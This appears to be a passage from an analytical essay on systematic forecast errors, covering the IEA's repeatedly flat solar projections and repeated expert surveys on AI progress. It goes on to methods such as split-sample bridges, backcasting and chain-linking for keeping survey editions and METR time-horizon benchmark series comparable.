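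Koomey also objected that it was odd to expect no growth from continuing policies that had produced rapid growth for a decade. The objection is stronger where a government pays a fixed price to anyone who builds, because falling costs then attract more builders. Where a government buys a fixed amount each year, renewing the scheme does keep additions flat.

Hidden limits in the IEA's model are another possible cause. Modellers often cap the share of variable power, such as wind and solar, to represent the difficulty of running a grid on it. Koomey and colleagues had found such caps in the US Energy Information Administration's model when they studied its 1999 outlook. Three layers of limits kept wind power from growing, even with a high carbon tax. Koomey could not confirm that the IEA's model had similar caps, and noted that they would be a strange explanation anyway, because they would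 have had to take effect as soon as each projection began.

### The "not a forecast" defence

The agency answers its critics by saying that each scenario depends on its assumptions. It wrote in the 2024 outlook that it does not aim to predict what decision-makers will do. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, repeated at the launch of the 2025 edition that the scenarios are not forecasts, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. If governments later adopt stronger policies, solar power will exceed a projection that left them out, but the projection may still have been right given its assumptions.

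Many readers ignore the condition. *Unpacking IEA's World Energy Outlook 2017* (2017), from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, presents the New Policies Scenario as "a likely global energy trajectory". RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reports that people were again asking which scenario was the most likely after the 2025 edition came out. This misreading does not make the agency's defence wrong, but the agency has sometimes encouraged it. At the launch of the 2024 outlook, Birol argued that new data had "confirmed and reconfirmed" the agency's position on oil demand. Since the agency has cited outcomes in support of its projections, it has little reason to object when critics use outcomes to challenge them.

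The policy condition could explain why the errors are all in the same direction, since governments strengthened their support for solar power more often than they weakened it. It is harder to tell whether policy can also explain the size and timing of the errors.

An opinion piece in pv magazine USA, based on Hoekstra's chart, notes that in almost every edition the solar projection was too low from its first year. New policy is unlikely to explain an error that early, because governments have little time to pass a law, and developers little time to respond, within a year of publication. Some subsidy rules cause sudden rushes to build before a deadline, but the deadline is often already in the law, where modellers can see it. In a reply quoted in the same piece, Hoekstra argues that if policy explained every gap, governments would have had to add large unplanned subsidies each year, which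 they did not always do.

A single policy can also have a small effect. When the United States extended its solar tax credits by two years at the end of 2020, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its forecast for 2021 to 2024 by 17.7 GW, or about 4.4 GW a year. In 2024, the world added about 440 GW more than the flat projection in the 2018 edition. China is a much bigger market and its decisions matter more, but it would take a great many measures like the US extension to account for that gap.

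The agency could settle the question by rerunning the model behind an old edition with the policies governments later adopted. The defence would hold if the result came close to the real additions, but if it still fell far short, the fault would lie in the model. Hoekstra complains that outsiders cannot see how the model works, which would prevent anyone else from running this test. On the public evidence, the policy condition explains why the projections tended to be too low, but not why edition after edition projected that additions would stop growing in its first years.

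The line between projection and forecast is also less clear than the defence requires, because the Stated Policies Scenario depends on predictions about policy, even if the agency doesn't call them that. For this scenario, which replaced the New Policies Scenario in 2019, staff decide which government targets have firm enough measures behind them to count. In the 2024 edition, they included the European Green Deal but left the European Union's target of a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030 to another scenario. Evans and Viisainen describe this as judging how serious each target is and whether governments will follow it through.

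### Other forecasters and the agency's own forecast

Commercial forecasters, who do try to predict what will happen, also underestimated solar power. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly additions to reach no more than 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Actual additions in 2024 were more than four times as high. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that the world would add between 124 and 157 GW in 2021. By early 2021 it had raised the range to between 160 and 209 GW and admitted that its past forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it.

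This partly excuses the agency, since firms with paying customers also forecast too low, even though they were free to allow for future policies. It also weakens the agency's defence, because it suggests that something other than the policy condition was probably involved, such as a shared failure to foresee how fast costs would fall and factories would expand. The agency was still at the cautious end. Its forecast for 2021, published that spring, was 145 GW, below BloombergNEF's lowest figure and well below IHS Markit's 181 GW.

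That forecast came from the agency's report on renewables, which is separate from the outlook. The report's main case covers the next five or six years, and the agency does call it a forecast. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, compared how much renewable capacity of all kinds three editions forecast the world would add from 2022 to 2026.

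| Edition | Forecast additions, 2022–2026 (GW) | Revision (GW) | Revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 | – | – |
| 2021 | 1,496 | +404 | +37 |
| 2022 | 1,920 | +424 | +28 |

The agency called the 2022 change its largest ever upward revision of the renewables forecast. It said that high fuel prices had made renewables more attractive, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led importing countries, especially in Europe, to value energy produced at home. It raised its forecasts by 30 percent for the European Union, 50 percent for Germany, 60 percent for Spain, and 35 percent for China after a new five-year plan.

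These are good reasons for the second revision, but they explain less of the first, which came before the invasion and made up about half of the 76 percent increase. Fuel prices had started to rise in 2021, which may explain some of the first revision.

Even after two large upward revisions, the forecast was too low. The world added 560 GW of renewables in 2023, then about 540 GW of solar power alone in 2024 and 605 GW in 2025. These add up to 1,705 GW, excluding all additions in 2022 and wind power in 2024 and 2025. The agency expected more than 500 GW of new solar power in 2026, which would take the total well past the forecast of 1,920 GW.

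The agency has also lowered its forecasts when policy turned against renewables. In its 2025 renewables report, it cut its forecast for US solar power by almost 40 percent, or about 140 GW by 2030, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. It cut its forecast for renewables in China by 5 percent, or 129 GW, because of new rules on auctions and grid connection. Although the United States and China are two of the largest markets, the two cuts together equal about 6 percent of the 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity in the global forecast, much less than either of the earlier upward revisions.

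### Current Policies returns

The agency has changed its scenarios several times, which makes the solar record harder to follow. Leaving out the scenarios that work backwards from a climate goal, the main sets were:

| Editions | Policies already in force | Firm plans added | Pledges added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Current Policies | New Policies | – |
| 2019 | Current Policies | Stated Policies | – |
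| 2020 | – | Stated Policies | – |
| 2021–2024 | – | Stated Policies | Announced Pledges |
| 2025–2026 | Current Policies | Stated Policies | – |

Some readers saw the 2019 change as a new attitude to renewables. The opinion piece in pv magazine USA credited the agency with creating two scenarios that year and suggested that Hoekstra's criticism had helped prompt them. One of the two, the Sustainable Development Scenario, had already appeared in the 2017 edition. The other, Stated Policies, replaced New Policies, and Evans and Viisainen treat the old and new scenarios as a single series when they compare editions.

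TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency left out the Announced Pledges Scenario in 2025 because several countries had not yet submitted the climate plans it is based on. Readers therefore lost a comparison they had been able to follow since 2021, although the same edition restored the one for Current Policies.

The agency restored the Current Policies scenario in its 2025 edition, and the scenario again shows flat solar additions. They average 540 GW a year to 2035, about the same as in 2024. According to pv magazine, the agency attributes the stall mainly to the difficulty of integrating more solar power into grids. Under Stated Policies, additions reach about 650 GW a year, and solar power grows by 344 percent by 2035.

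In 2025, the first year of the flat projection, additions were 605 GW, 12 percent above the projected average. For that average to hold through 2035, additions would have to fall to about 534 GW a year over the remaining ten years. China accounts for most of the excess, since its additions rose from 324 to 368 GW.

The earlier flat projections are a reason to doubt this one, but they do not show that it is wrong, since growth in any technology eventually levels off. Solar power now has a much larger share of electricity than it had in 2018, so grid limits are a more plausible constraint on growth than they were then. The agency also forecast a dip in additions for 2026 in its 2025 renewables report. That report's forecast of almost 600 GW for 2025 was close to the actual figure, though it was published when most of the year was over.

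Evans found little change in the main scenarios of the 2026 outlook. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the agency's separate *Renewables 2026* forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar power between 2026 and 2031. Spread over six years, that is 600 GW a year, almost exactly the 2025 level. This forecast is therefore also roughly flat, although the agency presents it as an expectation and cannot explain the flatness by a policy condition. Hannam (2026), in *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, presents a new book on the agency's consistent underestimation of solar output, so the old criticism is still current.

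### Projections that were too high

The same outlooks also overestimated fossil fuel use. In the 2015 edition's Current Policies scenario, fossil fuel use kept growing at historical rates and the world was heading for 3.5C of warming. By 2024 the agency projected that demand for coal, oil and gas would each peak before 2030, with warming of 2.4C. Part of that fall arises because the 2015 figures exclude planned policies, while the 2024 figures include the firm ones. The rest reflects new policies and cheaper technology, including the solar power that the agency had left out.

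The agency also announced a "golden age of gas" in 2012, which high prices cut short in the energy crisis of the early 2020s. A shock overturned that single forecast, whereas the solar projections were wrong even in years without such shocks.

Some critics think the agency now leans too far the other way. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* argues that all projections in the 2024 edition assumed countries would meet their energy transition goals. That claim is too strong, because the Stated Policies scenario includes only goals backed by firm measures. But between 2020 and 2024 the agency published no scenario limited to existing law, so readers who doubted countries' plans had no projection that left those plans out.

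Nuclear power is the clearer example of the opposite. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency projected more than 3,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the world had about 350 GW that year. A forecast of no growth would have been much closer. The agency had extrapolated from a boom in reactor orders that was about to end. Construction costs in the United States then rose as builders gained experience, whereas the cost of solar panels fell.

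Replacing the flat solar line with one that continues recent growth would carry the same risk. If additions kept growing by 35 percent a year, as they did from 2020 to 2025, the world would add about 2,700 GW in 2030, three-quarters of what the agency expects from 2026 to 2031 in total. Lopez and colleagues expect yearly additions to reach 1,000 GW by 2030. That would require growth of about 11 percent a year, close to the 12 percent in 2025.

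## Repeated surveys about AI progress

The most quoted figure from surveys of AI experts is the estimated date by which machines will be able to do everything people do. Unlike a projection of solar installations, it can't be checked a year later, so readers judge these surveys mainly by how the date moves between editions. AI Impacts asks a new sample of researchers each time, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, returns to the same people.

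### New respondents each time

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply. The headline date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50 percent.

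| Edition | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved only one year earlier, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. Researchers who thought the yearly chance was constant would have moved the date to about 2067, so opinion had in effect shifted by seven years. Over the next year, the wait fell by another 14 years. The language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold came out between the first two surveys, and the chatbot ChatGPT and the more capable model GPT-4 came out in the year before the 2023 survey. Researchers may have been slow to react to the earlier systems and then caught up, or they may have found the later ones more surprising,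 and the dates fit both explanations.

Unlike the date for every task, the date for every occupation became almost 30 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Researchers can hardly have grown more confident about every task and much less confident about every occupation over the same six years, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Much of the movement in the occupations date is probably noise. Fewer people answer that question (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for every task), and the average curve is nearly flat where it reaches 50 percent. If the curve is rising by a quarter of a percentage point a year at that point, a different mix of respondents that lowers it by two points would move the headline date eight years later.

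The 2023 survey's dates for AI being able to do every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) contradict each other. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the date for every occupation should come no later than the date for every task. AI Impacts assigns the questions to respondents at random, so the 69-year gap, which was 104 years in 2022, must come mostly from the wording. Someone who reads "every task" may think of typical tasks, while someone who reads "all occupations" may look for the hardest job to automate. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and three colleagues also found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

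Comparing answers to the same question across editions avoids most of the wording problem, although the team changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. But a cross-section can't show how individuals revise their forecasts. If the median date falls from 2060 to 2047, everyone may have moved their forecast 13 years earlier, or only a minority may have moved theirs, by several decades, or nobody may have changed their mind and more people who expected earlier dates may have replied. Testing whether individuals react too little to news requires at least two answers from each person.

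Researchers can sometimes link one person's answers across separate surveys by matching names. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, point out that two earlier survey teams, one of them AI Impacts in 2022, matched some of their respondents to answers from 2016. Matching includes only people who published at the sampled conferences in both periods and replied both times, so it leaves out anyone who entered or left the field in between.

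Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the survey's nearer-term milestones and got a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The experts did only slightly better than someone who always answers 50 percent, who would score 0.25. The scorer had to judge somewhat subjectively whether AI had reached each milestone, and changing the verdict on two of them raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

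AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but people still quote the dates from the 2023 survey. Those dates reflect what researchers thought in October 2023, so they don't account for the many developments since.

### The same people nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have top records in scored forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

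Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. Each wave has five or six questions, and the institute decides in advance how it will judge the answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early waves. Respondents usually give long surveys about AI less attention, and few such surveys pay for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute had planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, but it repeated one after about nine months, in the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question used a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are a level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is an 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture a 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. Panellists gave a probability for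 each level that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute used these to calculate each person's probability-weighted average level. It then compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

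These average changes were small, but 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. The other 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer. A cross-section with the same averages would have hidden the larger changes in both directions and suggested that nearly everyone had moved up a little.

Some of the large moves probably weren't changes of mind. People who answer the same difficult question nine months apart, without looking up what they wrote before, will give somewhat different answers even if they learned nothing. An analyst needs at least three waves to separate this noise from real revision. Suppose a panellist believes 8 throughout and answers 8.5, then 7.6, then 8.1. The changes are −0.9 and +0.5, because the low middle answer lowers the first change and raises the second. If the noise in each answer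 is independent with variance v, and changes in belief are unpredictable, the covariance between one change and the next is −v, which gives an estimate of the noise. If panellists react too slowly to news, their real revisions will tend to go in the same direction, which makes this estimate too low.

Taking part in the panel also changes members' opinions to some extent. The institute publishes each wave's results, so panellists can see how the others answered, and as questions resolve they will learn how accurate they were. Superforecasters started 0.36 of a level below the experts and finished 0.17 below. They may have responded more strongly to the year's evidence, or moved towards the experts' published answers. The institute could find out which by withholding the earlier results from a random half of the panel before the next repeat.

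Who agrees to take part can affect a panel's results, as in any survey. Among respondents, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of respondents. Reweighting the answers to match the invited group changed the results very little. Members also drop out, and expert completions fell by 23 percent between the first two waves and by another 4 percent before the third. Comparing only people who answered twice stops departures from creating a false shift in opinion, but does not show how the views of those who left have changed. A panel recruited in 2025 will also include a shrinking share of the people working on AI as newcomers enter the field.

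A repeated question can change if the background information shown with it changes. The institute gives panellists a recent figure as a starting point. For the share of US work hours done with help from generative AI, it gave 2 percent, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, which is nine times the figure shown but only about four times the revised midpoint. If the institute repeats the question with the new baseline, the forecasts may rise for that reason alone.

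The spring 2026 wave also added a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. After allowing for the 20 percent chance that it does not happen by 2100, the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2058.

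This is not an upward revision of AI Impacts' 2047 forecast, because the panel has different members, the target is easier, and the institute reports the median expert, whereas AI Impacts averages everyone's curves. Panellists were also predicting what the panel will say, a format that is easy to misreport, and the institute had to reword a result from the first wave for this reason.

By Wave 10 of its survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was asking many of its questions separately for slow and rapid AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 1.65 million if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If the institute repeats the question, a change in these figures would show that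 panellists had changed their minds about how AI affects disease, whereas a single forecast would also change when they revised their views on the pace of AI.

### Forecasts that events overtook

When the spring 2026 wave opened, METR's time horizon benchmark put the longest software task that an AI model could complete with 80 percent reliability at about 1.5 hours of a skilled person's work. Panellists predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With almost eight months of the year left, the record was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts'.

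From 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score that any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems. When the panellists answered, the best models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, and GPT-5.2 then solved five.

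Luck matters because there are only 15 problems. A model that solves one hard problem in five on average would solve at least five of the 15 about 16 percent of the time. The institute will also resolve the question by the highest score, which favors lucky results. Forecasters who considered only how capable the models would be were likely to guess too low. But the median expert had expected five correct answers to take five years.

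In the wave that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the institute asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematical questions in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

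The experts had thought success by 2040 more likely than not, so the proof doesn't contradict their forecast, but it came early. A constant yearly chance of just under 6 percent gives a 60 percent chance of success by the end of 2040 and about a 7 percent chance by November 2026. Anyone who expected AI to improve over the period would have put the chance in that first year even lower.

The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for predicting future events. In February 2026 Good Judgment, which maintains the list of superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute had announced that AI agents had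 probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models. The order did not meet the question's definition because the models had already been released. Under a slightly looser definition, the same order would have made this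 another forecast overtaken by events.

### Slow updating, poor extrapolation or selective attention

A list of forecasts that events have already overtaken makes forecasters look too cautious. If panellists expect a benchmark score by 2030 and a model reaches it in 2026, the mistake is visible in 2026. If they expect self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, as the median expert does, and the share turns out to be 8 percent, nobody can confirm the mistake until 2030. In the first few years, nearly all the visible misses on long-range questions will therefore be forecasts that underestimated progress.

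Even perfect forecasters would have such misses. If an event has a constant yearly chance and a median date five years away, it has a 13 percent chance of happening in the first year. With a median date 15 years away, the chance is about 4.5 percent. The panel had answered 50 to 60 questions by July 2026, so its members could expect a few such misses even if they had no bias. The coding result was more surprising than most, since an event with a median date five years away has about a 3 percent chance of happening in the first three months. But a few surprises of that size among 50 or 60 questions are not strong evidence of bias.

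Questions with numerical answers and fixed resolution dates are a fairer test because they show overestimates and underestimates together. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 such questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, possibly by chance.

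The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risks. It reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. In the new panel, they also started with lower forecasts than the other group and revised them more, as people would if they were correcting an earlier mistake.

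More recent forecasters did better. In a survey for 2025 by the AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks. It was too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The participants may not be typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey partly measures belief that AI will automate its own research and its capabilities will surge, and that people who believe this have more reason to take part and to expect high scores.

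Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do and, in several cases, to overestimate related developments such as publications or public attention, so a general tendency to underestimate AI does not explain all of these results. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in one person's predictions. The technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay from 2021, mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo credits the technical successes to a willingness to extend straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction.

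A straight line on a logarithmic chart means steady doubling, so the panel's time horizon forecasts can be checked for it. The rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December is 1.18 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. The experts were evidently able to extrapolate exponential growth over that period. However, their median forecast for when the time horizon would reach eight hours was 2030. That is only 1.23 more doublings from 3.4 hours, so each would take about three years.

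| Group | Doubling time implied for 2026 | Doubling time implied afterwards | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 months | about 3 years | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 7 months | about 15 months | 2028 |
| Eight months of growth at the 2026 pace, continued | 7 months | 7 months | autumn 2027 |

The medians of two questions need not fit together exactly, and the second column depends on when in the year the median falls. The difference is still too large for rounding to explain. Experts expected the pace of 2026 to slow sharply from January 2027. They may have had a reason, such as a shortage of computing power or of long tasks to test models on, and a trend has to end at some point. But a forecaster who always expects growth to slow just after the next edition will make the same error each time growth continues, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power.

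Slow updating is the hardest explanation to test because it concerns how much people change their forecasts when they learn something, and the panel has repeated only one question so far. The average answer rose by 0.20 on a ten-level scale. That may be too little for a year in which the models improved so much, or it may be reasonable, because the question is about 2040, the scale is coarse, and people who thought AI would be about as important as electricity had already allowed for a great deal of progress.

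With a third answer from the same people, Nordhaus's regression of each revision on the last would have up to 264 pairs of revisions from experts and superforecasters, and a standard error of about 0.06. The slope would show whether people who had revised upwards by more than average did so again. The constant would absorb the effect of events that moved all the panellists together, so there would still be only one pair of average revisions for testing whether the panel as a whole reacts too slowly. More frequent surveys would supply more pairs, and some small teams already publish new forecast dates every few months, as in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

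## Keeping editions comparable when questions or measures change

On a fast-moving subject, a question can lose its meaning even if its wording stays the same. A publisher who keeps the old wording may end up with a consistent trend in something that no longer matters, but one who rewrites the question cannot tell readers whether a difference between editions comes from a change in the forecast or in the question.

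AI benchmarks become less meaningful when the best models solve nearly everything and their scores bunch near the top. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this tends to happen within one to three years. METR had this problem with its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time people need, at which a model's estimated success rate is 50 percent. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks, none of which takes people longer than 30 hours.

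METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes instead of failing a few. Better performance would have lowered the result because failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve of success rate against task length, and with few long tasks to constrain it, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

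The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by comparison with professionals as they performed in 2025. Without that date, the same words would describe a harder test in each edition as professionals did more of their work with AI. Fixing the date does not help if AI abilities develop unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at work a computer can check, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If a survey asks only when AI will reach "human level", two people who agree on all of this can give dates decades apart because they count different abilities.

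### Asking both questions at once

In a split-sample bridge, the publisher gives a random half of the respondents the old wording and the other half the new wording. Suppose the forecast for human-level AI in a survey's 2024 edition was 2045. In 2026, respondents with the old wording say 2041 and those with the new wording say 2036. The headline forecast is now nine years earlier. The four years from 2045 to 2041 are a change of belief, because the wording was the same in both editions. The five years from 2041 to 2036 come from the wording, because the two halves answered at the same time. The publisher can print 2036, report a revision of four years and drop the old wording from the next edition.

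Splitting the sample between two wordings makes the estimate from each noisier. If the full sample has a typical sampling error of two years, each half has an error of about 2.8 years, and the difference between the halves has an error of four years. A five-year wording effect is then hard to tell from chance. Giving both wordings to everyone would reduce the noise, but people who have just given one date tend to keep the next consistent with it.

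AI Impacts ran a bridge of this kind in 2023. In earlier editions it had asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and it now gave some respondents a version that added "within the next 100 years". The mean answer was 16.2 percent without the time limit and 14.4 percent with it, and the median was 5 percent for both. A time limit cannot raise a consistent person's probability, so the difference is in the expected direction, but it is small. With 655 to 1,321 answers to each wording and a plausible spread of 25 percentage points between individuals, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

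A bridge measures the effect of wording only for the year in which the publisher runs it. In AI Impacts' 2022 results, the "all occupations" date was 104 years later than the "every task" date. Subtracting that gap from the 2023 "all occupations" date would have given an "every task" date of 2012, when the actual 2023 result was 2047.

### Recalculating earlier editions

Backcasting applies the new method to the old data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has done this for consumer prices. Until 1983 its main price index counted house prices and mortgage interest as the cost of owning a home, so rising interest rates pushed up measured inflation. The bureau then switched to an estimate of what owners would pay to rent their homes. It did not revise the earlier official figures, because contracts and government payments depend on them, but it also publishes a research series that applies current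 methods back to 1978. Inflation in 1980 was 13.5 percent in the official index and about 11 percent in the research series. Economists need the research series to compare inflation across decades.

METR recalculated earlier results in January 2026, when it released version 1.1 of its time horizon. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so it added longer ones. It also removed flawed tasks. The estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, while the one for GPT-5 rose by about 55 percent from 2 hours 17 minutes. Because estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth, to 131 days. METR still shows the version 1.0 series, which ends with models from November 2025, beside the new one.

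The next change, in March 2026, was to the curve fitting and involved no new tasks. METR had been using a penalty that made its curves slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours before the correction and 12 after. The difference between that model's February figure and another model's April figure would therefore reflect the correction as well as any progress.

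Backcasting fails when the old data lack the information that the new question or measure requires. A publisher can average the 2016 answers in a new way, but it cannot find out how the 2016 respondents would have answered a differently worded question at the time. It also cannot run a withdrawn AI model on new tasks. Old models that are still available may fail nearly all the harder tasks, so their scores would show little about how they differ.

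Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI recalculated scores for a selection of notable models after correcting FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The remaining models have only their old scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that its composite index rescales these old scores according to the share of faulty problems. In the first three tiers, 43 percent of problems were faulty, so the highest possible old score was 57 percent, and a model that scored 30 percent now gets 30/57, or about 53 percent. This adjustment is accurate only if the faulty problems were about as hard as the rest.

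### Joining two series at an overlap

Chain-linking needs less work than backcasting. The publisher finds a point that both series cover, calculates the ratio between the two figures there, and multiplies the whole old series by it. This keeps every growth rate in the old series and removes the jump at the join.

The method assumes that the ratio at the overlap holds everywhere else, and METR's results show how large the error can be when it doesn't. Suppose METR had re-estimated only GPT-5 and raised all its older figures by the same 55 percent. The figure for the GPT-4 version whose estimate actually fell by more than half would have been more than three times too high. Multiplying all the figures by a constant does not change how fast they grow, so the doubling time for the older models would have stayed the same and nobody would have noticed that the trend was steeper.

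In a survey of dates, the publisher must also decide whether to treat the effect of new wording as a fixed number of years or a fixed proportion of the wait. In the 2026 example, the old wording gave a wait of 15 years and the new wording a wait of 10. If the new wording always takes five years off the wait, the 2024 edition would have given 2040. If it always takes a third off, the 2024 edition's wait falls from 21 years to 14, and its date becomes 2038. The revision between the two editions is four years under the first assumption and two under the second. One bridge cannot show which assumption is right, though a second bridge a few years later might.

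A change of method usually affects growth rates less than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not rule out the second kind, because METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. The change of task suite affected the doubling time more than any of these variants did, which supports METR's view that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

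### Separating method from evidence

Publishers like to report how much of a revision came from new evidence and how much from a new method. The answer can depend on which of the two they change first. Suppose the survey keeps its wording but replaces the mean with the median, a choice that moved one of the AI Impacts dates by decades. The publisher still has the old answers, so it can calculate all four combinations:

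| | 2024 answers | 2026 answers |
|---|---|---|
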